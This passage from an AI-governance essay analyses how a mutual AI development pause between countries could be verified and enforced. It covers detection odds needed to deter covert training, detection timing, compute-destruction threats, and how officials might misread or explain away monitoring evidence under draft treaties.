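Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to two countries that have paused AI development. In the paper's example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and secretly advancing while the other waits at 3.2. Cheating undetected is worth 0.7 more than complying. If the rival finds out and restarts its own program, the cheater ends up in the race, which is 2.2 worse than cheating undetected. A 32% chance of detection (0.7 divided by 2.2) is therefore enough to deter cheating.

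A government may want much more than that, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Gan's values are illustrative, and the model assumes that every finding is true and public. In reality, deterrence depends on the chance of a finding that leads to a response. If governments acted on only one finding in three, even a 90% chance of detection would give a 30% chance of a penalty, too low to deter cheating in this example.

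The wronged country must also prefer responding to waiting. In Gan's example it does, because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting while its rival advances at only 0.6. Responding could be more dangerous under Plan A, which lets countries keep adding chips while holding back better algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and riskier than if the countries had never signed. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's writers, similarly calls the deal's breakdown a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. A government that believed this might ignore a modest breach rather than end the deal, so an agreement needs smaller penalties that governments would be willing to use.

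The AI Futures Project's safeguard against the deal breaking down is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips, but would expect to lose its own in return. This may deter a country from openly abandoning the deal, but it is far too drastic a response to an unexplained hash mismatch.

### Finding out in time

Punishment after a training run has finished may deter the next one, but it doesn't remove the new model. The deadlines for explanations and access in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues add up to about six days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could break the draft's training limit in less than four days, so this process would be too slow to stop it. The process could still interrupt a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's.

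A lead over a rival can last longer, but it also shrinks during a pause. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work at the beginning of a mutual pause, it would take 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so catching up would take only 8.6 months if the work resumed one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it resumed two years in. Discovering the secret work ten months after it began would therefore be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

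Gan concludes that a long agreement needs a response standard that changes with the date, an earlier scheduled restart, or other safeguards. Monitoring also has to intensify as the time available shrinks, and eventually it would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. In the main example, monitoring reaches that point after about 19 months. Halving its cost delays that point to almost 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

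More frequent checks can speed up detection, but Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks twice as timely costs about twice as much. They add that saving a few hours may not be worth the money if political deliberation takes days. An agreement could save more time by requiring an automatic pause while officials deliberate. If each unexplained alarm stopped only the affected group of chips for two days, the developer would lose about a week of one group's work a year to the three or four false alarms in the earlier illustration. The pause would also have to prevent staff from copying weights or deleting files.

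Late evidence still has some value. Cankaya's system keeps a permanent record of hashes, so if the operator had to keep the data, a verifier could request it later and examine it with better software. A cheater would then have to fool future tests as well as current ones.

### When officials explain the evidence away

People have to decide what the evidence from monitoring equipment means, and some critics of Plan A see this as its weakest point. A regulator who is too close to the companies, or a leader who has staked their reputation on the deal, may accept an innocent explanation because the alternative is unwelcome, and better sensors wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

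*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan lacks a procedure for settling international disputes short of destroying chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

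The same critic thinks compute destruction would deter less reliably than nuclear weapons do. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning about dangerous AI would probably come from experts who disagree with one another. A government might hesitate over a real danger, or use a doubtful one as an excuse to cripple its rival's economy.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose, and the project invited suggestions for better institutions. The member argued that open research combined with the threat of compute destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each dispute case by case. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't address the critic's objection that governments may refuse to sign without knowing how they would settle disputes.

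Supporters can also reply that the plan relies on incentives rather than on honest officials. Incentives help against a government that weighs the consequences and decides to cheat, but less against officials who misread a warning because they want the deal to work. Sharing the evidence widely would make a warning harder to suppress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, which would each assess it independently. Neither country's officials could then suppress a finding alone, although both governments might still prefer to overlook it.

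Officials can also overreact to weak evidence, as the United States and its allies did over Iraq. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. A few unexplained alarms a year would make this easier, especially if nobody had told the public to expect false alarms.

Researchers working on AI verification have written much less about deciding what a mismatch means than about detection. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside the scope of their report. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the technical measures in eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, but leave out the institutions that would resolve disputes and punish violations. Baker and colleagues deal with ambiguous findings in a short appendix.

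The draft by Scher and colleagues covers responses in the most detail but doesn't define its standards of proof. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for protective actions, which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on AI hardware. Protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state taking them must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council reviews these actions only afterward.
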